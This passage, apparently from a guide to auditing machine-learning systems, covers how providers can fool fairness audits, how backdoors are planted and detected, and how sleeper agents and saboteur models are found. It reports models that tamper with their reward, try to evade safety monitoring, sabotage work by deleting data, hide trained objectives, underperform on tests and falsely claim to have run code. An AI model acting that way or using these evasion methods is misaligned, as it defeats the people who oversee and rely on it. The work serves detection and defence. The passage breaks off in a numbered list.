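Chauhan and colleagues got nearly identical results on the COMPAS data. The attack's success depended on the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. SHAP began to fail at a score of about 0.5 and got gradually worse as the score rose, while LIME worked until about 0.75 and then failed abruptly.

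Their proposed defence, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. It also held up until about 0.75, but then declined more slowly than LIME. The researchers acknowledge that they tested it only against detectors built for LIME or SHAP, so a provider that expected SHLIME might defeat it. The product is also hard to interpret, because two negative values multiply to a positive one.

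An auditor can avoid the problem by using real applicants. The lender's records probably contain pairs of applicants who are alike in most features but live in different districts, and the auditor can compare the scores they received at the time. A consistent difference of about 40 points would contradict an explanation that gives the district no weight.

The auditor can also test whether the system detects artificial applications. For example, the auditor could give a northern and a southern applicant the same impossible detail, a credit card older than their credit history. If the northern applicant's score rises by 40 points more than the southern applicant's, the system probably treats artificial applications differently from real ones.

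### When the company chooses the explanation

A provider that computes the explanations itself doesn't need to disguise its model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most useful explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan benefits from an explanation the applicant can't contest.

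The company can choose the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the comparison data. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions were the same. A company could therefore train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations.

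Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query a model should ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly. Reading the source code would expose crude tricks, but there is no single correct explanation to compare the company's version with. Popoola and Sheppard likewise consider fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations.

This is good advice for an auditor looking for discrimination. But the lender still has to give applicants reasons, so someone has to check those too.

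Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022), by Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, analyses audits that test whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature. For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, a single query can be enough if the auditor receives a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest application on the other side of the cutoff. That application differs from the real one in every feature the model uses, so one honest answer reveals them all.

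A dishonest provider could instead return an application with only the debt changed. The auditor could confirm with one more query that this change leads to approval, but not that it is the smallest change that would.

### Checking explanations from outside

A consumer group without access to the model could collect the decisions and explanations that many applicants received and look for contradictions. For example, the lender might tell one applicant that it refuses everyone with a debt above 18,000 euros and a missed payment. If it approved another applicant with both, that explanation is false.

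In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many cases such a check needs. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model's decisions within some region around the applicant. The auditor counts how often the rule and the decisions disagree, which requires other applicants in the same region. The number of cases needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

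Among 10,000 applicants, about 100 will fall in a region that covers 1% of the population, but a region that covers one person in a million will probably contain nobody else.

Extra features can shrink these regions very quickly. In a case constructed in the paper, a straight-line explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With thirty features, that is at most about one person in 69 trillion. The case is artificial, and loan data may be much more regular, but it shows that collecting more complaints won't always help.

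The result doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP explanation doesn't define a region. The authors are more hopeful about Anchors, a method that gives ranges of values within which the decision rarely changes. They think auditors can check its explanations on tables with few features.

The auditor in this analysis can't choose which applications to examine. An auditor with query access could place test applications inside the region, although a disguised model might treat them differently from real ones. In both cases, the auditor should ask the provider to state which other applicants each explanation applies to, because an outsider can't test the explanation otherwise.

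### Altered answers

Testing decisions instead of explanations helps only if the auditor gets the same answers as customers. A provider often knows which queries come from an auditor, because regulators usually announce audits in advance. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how few answers a provider would have to change to manipulate the audit.

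Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and measures the gap in approval rates. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point. The provider can therefore hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers and a gap of 0.05 by changing ten. The general formula for the number of changes, m, is:

m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min

Here d is the true gap in the audit set, ε is the largest gap the auditor allows, and n_min is the size of the smaller group. Groups of unequal size make manipulation easier. If the auditor sends 360 applications from one group and 40 from the other, two changed answers can hide a gap of 0.05.

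To catch this, the auditor can include check queries, which are applications whose true answers it already knows. If the provider changes one of those answers, the auditor will notice. The probability of catching at least one change is:

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The audit set has n queries, of which the provider changes m, and k of the queries are checks. The value q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query. If it recognises them all, q is 0 and the checks are useless. With an audit set of 400, the formula gives:

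| Changed answers (m) | Check queries (k) | Chance that a check goes unrecognised (q) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 120 | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 18% |

Forty checks therefore defend reasonably well against a provider hiding a gap of 0.05, but poorly against one hiding a gap of 0.01. A small gap above the limit is also the easiest to hide.

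Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from independent labelling or from the provider's public service. The lender's own logs are a better source, since they contain scores the provider returned for applications during ordinary business. The auditor can resend some of these applications to the same model version and compare the scores. A provider that keeps its own logs might recognise the repeats, so the auditor should also have the lender send some new applications through its normal channel first.

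### The Meta Ad Library

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a public Ad Library that anyone can search by keyword. Reuters reviewed internal documents about how the company managed the search results, and its report appears in Malay Mail as *‘Not findable’* (2026).

Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI, and were searching Meta's ad library to see how well the company dealt with them. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent.

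According to one memo, the staff eventually found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. The aim, as described in the documents, was to make problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the verification rule, and Meta added the tactic to a global playbook that it has used in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

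Meta replied that advertisements removed from the library also disappear from its platforms, and that reports of scams have fallen worldwide, according to Techzine's *Meta didn't do all it could to fend off scam ads*. The deletions protected some users, and the report doesn't describe Meta giving a false answer to any search. But the regulators were treating their searches as a sample of all the advertisements on the platforms. Once Meta had removed the scams from those results, they no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere.

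Check queries would not have exposed this, because the company had actually deleted the advertisements. An auditor could instead compare results from the usual searches with results from new ones the company had no chance to prepare for. If scams are much more common in the new results, the company has probably cleaned up the usual ones for the audit.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the EU's Digital Services Act over its handling of scam advertisements (AsiaOne, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). The Commission said it had found "millions of these deceptive advertisements" (CNA, *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*, 2026).

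### A different model after the audit

A provider can also answer every audit query honestly and replace the model later. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model can be without contradicting any answer the auditor received.

In their analysis, the auditor queries up to B people from a known population. Afterwards the company can use any model that makes the same decisions about those people. To create the largest possible gap, it would approve everyone it had refused in the favoured group and refuse everyone it had approved in the other group. N is the number of people whose decisions it would want to change. The auditor's queries protect at most B of them, so the company can always increase the gap by at least:

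(N − B) / s_max

Here s_max is the size of the larger group. If B is greater than N, the formula gives no guaranteed increase.

Suppose each group has 5,000 applicants and the audited model approves half of each, so the gap is zero. The company would want to reverse the decisions for 2,500 refused applicants in the favoured group and 2,500 approved applicants in the other, so N = 5,000. With 400 queries, the guaranteed increase in the gap is (5,000 − 400) / 5,000 = 0.92. If the auditor had used 200 queries to protect these decisions in each group, the new model could approve 96% of the favoured group and 4% of the other.

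The calculation assumes a worst-case company that knows exactly whom the auditor checked, has unlimited computing power, can use a model complex enough to memorise a separate decision for every person, and doesn't care whether its borrowers repay. In the paper's experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were consistently below the theoretical bound. A lender that approved almost all of one group and almost none of the other would also lose money and attract attention.

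But the same calculation favors the auditor by assuming that every query goes to someone whose decision the company would want to change. In practice, an audit set should also give a fair estimate of the original gap. If it has to include equal numbers from both groups and estimate the gap to within 0.05, about half the queries go to people whose decisions the company would leave alone. The guaranteed increase then rises to about 0.96, by the paper's formula for this case. Even with perfectly chosen queries, the auditor would need 4,750 to bring the increase down to 0.05.

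These figures show that a past audit places almost no mathematical limit on a later model, though they don't predict what a real lender would do. Any assurance about the later model has to come from controls on changes or from further tests. An auditor who returns after six months should use new applications, because the company can easily keep the model's answers to the original 400 unchanged. If the contract requires the provider to record a fingerprint of the model's weights, the auditor should also compare the current fingerprint with that of the audited version.

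A change can spoil an audit even if it isn't deliberate. Meta worked with independent scientists to study whether Facebook's recommendations polarise users. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that the study was later criticised because the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

### Comparing the defences

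Auditors have several ways to make manipulation harder, but each has a cost and leaves some room for cheating:

| Defence | How it works | Main cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private prior knowledge | The auditor compares the provider's answers with correct outcomes it has collected in secret | Collecting cases the provider doesn't know about | The provider can make changes that look like ordinary errors |
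| Hidden audit set | The provider answers a large set of cases without learning which answers the auditor reads | Scoring the whole set and running cryptographic software | The provider can alter answers across the whole set, or change the model later |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider proves a stated fact about the model without revealing the model | Heavy computation and the provider's active cooperation | The proof covers only the stated fact, and perhaps not the model in use |
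| Secure hardware | A protected processor runs the approved model and signs a record of it | Suitable machines and trust in their manufacturer | The provider can make decisions on other machines |
| Sampling live decisions | The auditor draws real decisions at random from the lender's records | Handling personal data and repeating the work | Applicants may suffer harm before the auditor finds it, and the company may alter its records |

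An auditor can use private prior knowledge to detect manipulation because a provider that changes its answers to look fair will usually make them less accurate. The auditor sets the highest error rate it would expect from an honest model and becomes suspicious if the provider's answers exceed it. The cases must stay secret because, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove, a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

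In their experiments with census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000 reduced the amount a provider could hide to zero for one easy task, recognising whether someone was smiling. Providers could still hide some differences in the other tasks, because honest providers' models also make many mistakes on harder problems and the auditor has to allow for them. Loan repayment is hard to predict, and refused applicants have no repayment record, so this defence is probably weak for the credit model.

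Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit set from the provider. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider scores them all and sends a cryptographic digest that commits it to those scores. The auditor then reads a random selection through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up entries in a database without revealing which ones. The computing time is modest, with one lookup taking about a millisecond in a very small database and 3.6 seconds in one of 8 gibibytes.

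One test of the method used the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute and a provider that wanted to hide half of the gap between racial groups. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 people, the provider had to change 39 answers, and 50 check queries caught it 68% of the time. When the audit set was hidden among 2,778 candidates, the provider had to change 156 answers, and 50 check queries caught it 90% of the time. But on a dataset of online posts where the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates and the gap was tiny, 50 check queries caught manipulation only 3% of the time.

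The improvement on the COMPAS data depends on how cautious the provider is. The figure of 156 changed answers assumes that the provider removes its whole gap to be safe, because it doesn't know which answers the auditor will read. If it removed only half the gap, it would change about 78 of the 2,778 answers, the same proportion as in the ordinary audit, so the check queries would catch it no more often. But its gap would then be exactly at the allowed limit, and it would fail about half the time by chance, depending on which answers the auditor read. That risk may deter some providers.

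Zero-knowledge proofs could give stronger guarantees. Godinot and colleagues describe existing protocols that prove a decision tree's training followed a fairness rule, and a newer one that certifies fairness on the data a model receives in use. The newer protocol would help against a swapped model because its evidence comes from live decisions. However, cryptographic approaches that need the platform's cooperation are intrusive, technically restrictive and still awaiting adoption, according to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues.

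Secure hardware can show which model ran on a particular processor, as in the enclave test of Google's Gemini model. This protects applicants only if every live score comes from that processor and the lender checks the signatures. If the provider uses the processor only for the audit, it can run a different model for customers.

The most practical first step for this lender is to sample live decisions. The lender already receives a score for every applicant, and the provider doesn't know which scores the auditor will later examine, so it would have to treat real applicants fairly to pass the audit. The auditor must draw the sample itself, because a company that chooses the sample can pick decisions that make it look fair. If the auditor suspects the lender too, it should compare the records with the letters applicants received and the loans the lender paid out.

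One lender may have too few applicants from a small group to find a disparity. Several lenders that use the same provider could combine their results without sharing applicants' data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes AUDITOPUS, a system in which each auditor shares only the number of queries and favourable decisions for each group. The paper tests it on language models used as classifiers and assumes that the queries look like ordinary traffic.

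Pooling creates another opportunity for fraud, because one of the auditors might be working for the provider. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones could make an unfair model appear fair by reporting invented counts. AUDITOPUS limits this by collecting the counts in rounds with a fixed number of queries and giving less weight to auditors whose new figures don't fit their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, it never passed a moderately or very unfair model. It was less reliable for models close to the limit, where a small error can change the verdict.

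Biswas and colleagues assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate with one another. Lenders with the same provider may coordinate, since they would all benefit from a clean result. A regulator should therefore include some auditors of its own.

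## Searching for hidden or malicious behaviour

A provider can answer every audit query honestly and still sell a model with a backdoor, perhaps without knowing about it. If the trigger is a loan of exactly 7,413 pounds, as in the opening example, the approval rates and explanations will probably look normal.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare triggers

If a trigger appears in a share p of all queries, the chance that n random tests include it at least once is:

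1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one query in a million, 100,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about three million tests, or roughly 3/p for a trigger that appears with probability p. A lender that receives 50,000 applications a year would take 60 years to collect that many, so the auditor would have to invent most of the test cases.

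The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the auditor will recognise the behaviour, but a single approval of a weak application looks like an ordinary mistake. The formula also applies only to triggers that turn up by accident. An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs in normal business and use it at will, so even three million clean results don't rule out such a trigger.

### Where hidden behaviour comes from

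An attacker can poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model to react to a trigger. The provider may then be a victim too, especially if it bought the data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that an attacker needs to alter only a tiny fraction of the data, or of the human ratings that developers use to train language models.

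Someone can also tamper with the model itself. An employee of the provider might change its weights, or an outsider might download an openly available model, alter it and publish it under a similar name. The original training data would then show no sign of the tampering.

Other hidden behaviour arises by accident during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards good results, which sometimes teaches the model to cheat the grader instead of doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Claude model trained on 80 tasks that the researchers knew it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring, although nobody had trained it to do either. OpenAI reports that unfinished versions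 of several leading models reason about what their grader will reward, without special prompting.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical audit. In its hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change any customer's application slightly so that the loan is approved, and it sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service.

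The paper has two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see:

- With black-box access, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier. An auditor who can query both the original and the altered model still can't find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, an assumption that secure online communication also relies on.
- With white-box access, an auditor still can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. The authors proved this for two particular training methods that use random features. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers have studied for years, are as hard as they appear.

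In both cases, "can't" means that no known or future method could do it in feasible computing time, as long as the assumptions hold. The theorem rules out a general certificate that a model from an untrusted provider has no backdoor. Some backdoors may still be detectable, since a careless attacker may leave plenty of traces. The white-box result also doesn't cover the training methods behind today's large language models.

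*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on hiding backdoors that are planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. During training, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough for this, an auditor with 1,000 such examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from an auditor with enough examples.

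An auditor rarely has those examples at the start, so this result helps most after an incident. A lender that discovers several hundred fraudulent loans could use them, along with ordinary loans, to reconstruct and block the trigger. The result doesn't apply if the attacker changed the weights directly.

### The sleeper agents experiment and later findings

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and co-authors trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove this backdoor. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoor could survive further training on good answers, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases, adversarial training made a model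 better at recognising its exact trigger, so it misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor.

The experiment showed that an existing backdoor can persist, but it did not show that models develop backdoors by themselves. Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a newer form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. It removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even though the researchers didn't know the triggers. Other researchers found that they could use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave.

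### Searching the training data

An auditor with outside-the-box access can look for poisoned records before examining the model. For a credit model, this means searching for unusual values that always occur with the same outcome. Suppose 200 training loans were for exactly 7,413 pounds and borrowers repaid all of them, although one in ten similar loans defaults. The probability of this by chance is less than one in a billion. With only 40 such loans it is about 1.5%, so a search through thousands of loan amounts would produce many false alarms.

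Poisoned text is harder to find because a trigger may be a style or a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Some methods therefore run the training examples through the model and look for a small cluster that produces unusual internal activity, which also requires the weights. Neither search helps if the attacker did not alter the data, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box construction, where the attacker uses the client's own data.

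### Probing a model with other models

An auditor with black-box access can have a second language model conduct the search. The auditor writes short descriptions of situations to test, and the second model turns each one into a conversation with the suspect model. A grading model then scores the transcripts for worrying or strange behaviour. A related method keeps the prompts that produced the strangest answers, varies them and tests the new versions.

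*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches to find more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour. For example, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claimed to have run code when it hadn't.

An automated search for triggers improves on random testing when prompts close to the trigger also produce slightly odd answers, because the software can use those answers to choose its next prompts. It is much less effective when only the exact trigger changes the model's behaviour. For example, if the trigger is an application for exactly 7,413 pounds, an application for 7,412 pounds gets an ordinary score, and the software has no reason to try 7,413 next.

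### Reading internal activity

When a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. An auditor with white-box access can record them and look for patterns that accompany bad behaviour.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for this. The auditor records the model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, then finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the sets. A high sum on new text raises an alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes detected imminent misbehaviour in sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though they were built from texts unrelated to the trigger.

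A probe with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to manage. Suppose a probe catches every trigger but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Probes are therefore more useful for ranking transcripts for human review than for blocking users automatically.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the audited model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Here a feature is a pattern of activity, not an input variable, and researchers can often label it, for example as "talk about government regulation". The auditor looks for features that are active for no obvious reason.

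In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria used sparse autoencoders to study models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. They identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But turning off many of the features that detected the trigger rarely stopped the switch, because other features controlled the behaviour. An auditor who disables a suspicious feature therefore has to test whether the backdoor still works.

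Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The auditor:

1. Takes a publicly available reference model that is presumed clean.
2. Trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Runs both models on a larger, varied set of prompts.
4. Ranks these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

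The reference model is never trained on the trigger, so it doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the difference should be largest on prompts at or near the trigger. One backdoor that the researchers planted responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstructed sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

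The method works only if some test prompts are close to the trigger. The researchers generated most of their 518 groups of prompts without reference to any backdoor but specified a few groups near the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible if the trigger is Harry Potter but less so if it is an arbitrary string of characters.

### Scanning for the trigger itself

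Language models memorise some of their training text. *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner built by researchers at Microsoft, uses this to search for triggers, the inputs that set off hidden behaviour. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out strings that keep recurring, and tests whether each one changes the model's outputs and internal activity in a suspicious way. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't have to guess the trigger.

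According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code.

The scanner looks for fixed strings, so it may miss triggers that depend on context. It also fails if the model didn't memorise the poisoned text. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried it on their own backdoor, although their method could strengthen those signs.

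### Testing for a suspected behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can try teaching it to the model and see how easily the model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on a few hundred examples of the behaviour but allow only a random 3–25% of the trainable weights to change. They then calculate:

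R = strength of the behaviour after limited training / strength after unrestricted training

A model that already has the hidden behaviour should need fewer changes to show it openly, which gives a higher R. The auditor compares this value with the results for a similar model, or for behaviours the suspect model is unlikely to have.

Kane and colleagues tried the method on the Qwen model that sometimes falsely claimed to have run code. With 5% of the weights free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. R was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which Chowdhury and colleagues' search had not found in the model.

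In a separate experiment, the researchers planted five behaviours and tried ten ways of prompting the models to reveal them. None of the prompting methods distinguished the altered models from clean ones, but limited training did. The training method doesn't reveal the trigger, and it can find only behaviours that the auditor thinks to test. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

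### Blind auditing exercises

Researchers test whether such tools work in practice by hiding a fault in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025 Marks and co-authors gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. Language models are often trained using a reward model, a second model that rates their answers, and these ratings have biases. The researchers had trained the language model to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

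*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. Anthropic reported that in a later replication, the model withstood red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) by testers with black-box access. *AuditBench* also describes an exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

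Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers built automated auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as a slight tendency towards self-promotion.

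### The AuditBench results

AuditBench is a larger test with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in them, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour by training models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to admit to it.

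An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and most runs gave it one additional tool:

| Additional tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
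| User sampling with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | The model continues an answer whose opening words the investigator supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | The investigator reads the results of earlier probing | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software adds activity associated with honest answers to the model's internal layers | 22.3% |

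The three best tools don't require access to the model's weights, though a provider's chat interface may not allow them. Text completion, user sampling and prefilling hardly helped when the investigator had to write its own prompts. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. The improvement came from having another model generate many varied prompts.

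White-box tools helped with some models. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version of that model, chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs and chat with a sparse autoencoder found it in 8, but generated prompts with prefilling found it in 15. For the hardest models, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

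These success rates overstate the investigator's accuracy because nine of its ten guesses can be wrong without any penalty. A company that received ten such guesses about its model would have to investigate them all. Some tools also produced false leads. Honesty steering often made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time checking them.

### Automated auditors and human reviewers

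In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who normally reviews Anthropic's models before release then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

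He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that the model was trying to harm the company at more than 97% for each of the three saboteurs and less than 50% for the two clean models. Coin tosses would get all five right only one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But two clean models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations correctly, but its final report left them out and its average scores barely reflected them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, for example, the average is still only about 2.08. An auditor should therefore read the highest-scoring conversations and not rely on averages or a summary.

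This was also an easy case, because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the saboteurs sometimes stated their aim outright. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well throughout an audit.

### Are planted faults too easy to find?

All these success rates come from faults that researchers planted, because they need to know the right answer to score an audit. Critics object that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this possibility, citing evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internal activity, whereas a fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out.

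Researchers can make planted faults harder to find. AuditBench, for example, trained its models not to disclose their behaviour. Most models with accidental faults have had no such training, so one that invents citations may do so for anyone who asks for sources. Planted faults could therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones, depending on the fault.

Researchers can also try the tools on faults that nobody planted. Chowdhury and colleagues' searches found many, and Kane and colleagues' method then identified one of them without using the prompts that trigger it. Bricken and colleagues' agent found odd behaviour in Claude 4 before its release, including a tendency for conversations to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". These cases show that the tools can find natural faults, but nobody can calculate a miss rate from them because the number of remaining faults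 is unknown.

Qi and colleagues' model is evidence for the critics' view. The researchers chose tasks that it could cheat on, but they didn't plant the wider misbehaviour that followed. The model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, and the researchers say that normal behavioural evaluations barely reveal the problem. They want new techniques, such as examining the model's internal activity. Auditors can at least include tasks with a visible score, since this model misbehaved on those.

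The objection seems strong enough that a company shouldn't treat 58% as its chance of finding a fault in its own model. The results are more useful for comparing tools, although doing well on only one kind of planted fault is weak evidence that a tool is good.

### What a company can do without the weights

A company that can only query a model can't use probes, sparse autoencoders or trigger scans, but it can still reduce the chance of receiving a tampered model and limit the damage if it receives one.

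The lender should ask who trained the model, whether it started from another company's model, who supplied the data, and which staff can change the weights. A tool that drafts refusal letters may combine an open model, one firm's additional training and another firm's software, and an attacker could have tampered with any of them.

A company that runs the model on its own computers should calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each file and compare it with the one the developer published, preferably obtained through a separate channel. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a match shows that nobody altered the file after publication, though the developer's version could already have contained malicious behaviour. Some file formats can also run code when opened, so the company should prefer formats that store only numbers. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the company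 has no file to check and depends on the version records in its contract.

Companies can limit the harm from hidden behaviour by giving each model only the permissions it needs. A credit model only needs to receive thirty values and return a score. The letter-drafting tool needs one applicant's details but not the power to approve loans or change records. Fixed rules outside the model can also limit the loss from a backdoor, for instance by requiring a person to approve any loan above a set amount.

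Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to inputs, which can disable a backdoor without anyone having to find it. If a loan amount of £7,413 triggers a backdoor in a lender's scoring model, the lender could round amounts to the nearest hundred pounds so that the trigger never reaches the model. It could also resend each approved application with the amount changed by a few pounds. If an application scores 800 at £7,413 and 520 at £7,420, the lender should investigate. A provider that knows about these checks could design a trigger that survives them, so the lender shouldn't disclose the details.

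A company can also look for a backdoor by monitoring how people use the model. A backdoor in a credit model benefits an attacker only when someone uses it to borrow money, and those loans stay in the lender's records. The lender can search them for approvals that its simple scorecard would have firmly refused, and for clusters of defaults that share an unusual detail. If 45 of 60 loans for exactly £7,413 default, the lender has strong evidence that something is wrong, and an investigator can use those loans to reconstruct the trigger.

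## Auditing language models and agents from their reasoning and records

The credit model turns thirty values into one number. The same lender may use a language model to write its refusal letters and an agent to pay its suppliers. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email or a payment system. It carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. An auditor has to examine both what the agent wrote and what it did.

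### What changes when a model writes and acts

A language model usually picks each word at random from those it rates as likely, so the same request can produce different answers. The lender could confirm with one more run of the credit model that a debt of 14,900 euros would have scored 602, but rerunning an agent once proves very little. Even if an auditor replays a task 50 times and never sees the error, the agent could still make it about 6% of the time.

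Feature attributions are also less useful for language models. The features are the words of the input, and each word of the output has its own set of attributions. A request of 1,000 words and an answer of 200 would produce 200,000 attributions, and an agent may repeat the process over hundreds of steps. The attributions might show that the word "invoice" mattered, but they wouldn't show whether the model misread an instruction.

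Many language models write out a chain of thought, an account of their reasons, before they answer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text can be part of how the model reaches its answer, but it can also leave out the factors that determined the answer.

### Testing the model's own account

In 2025 Chen and co-authors tested whether two models would mention a hint that had changed their answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the experiment and repeats it on other models. The questions were multiple-choice, from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The test works like this:

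1. Ask the question and record the answer.
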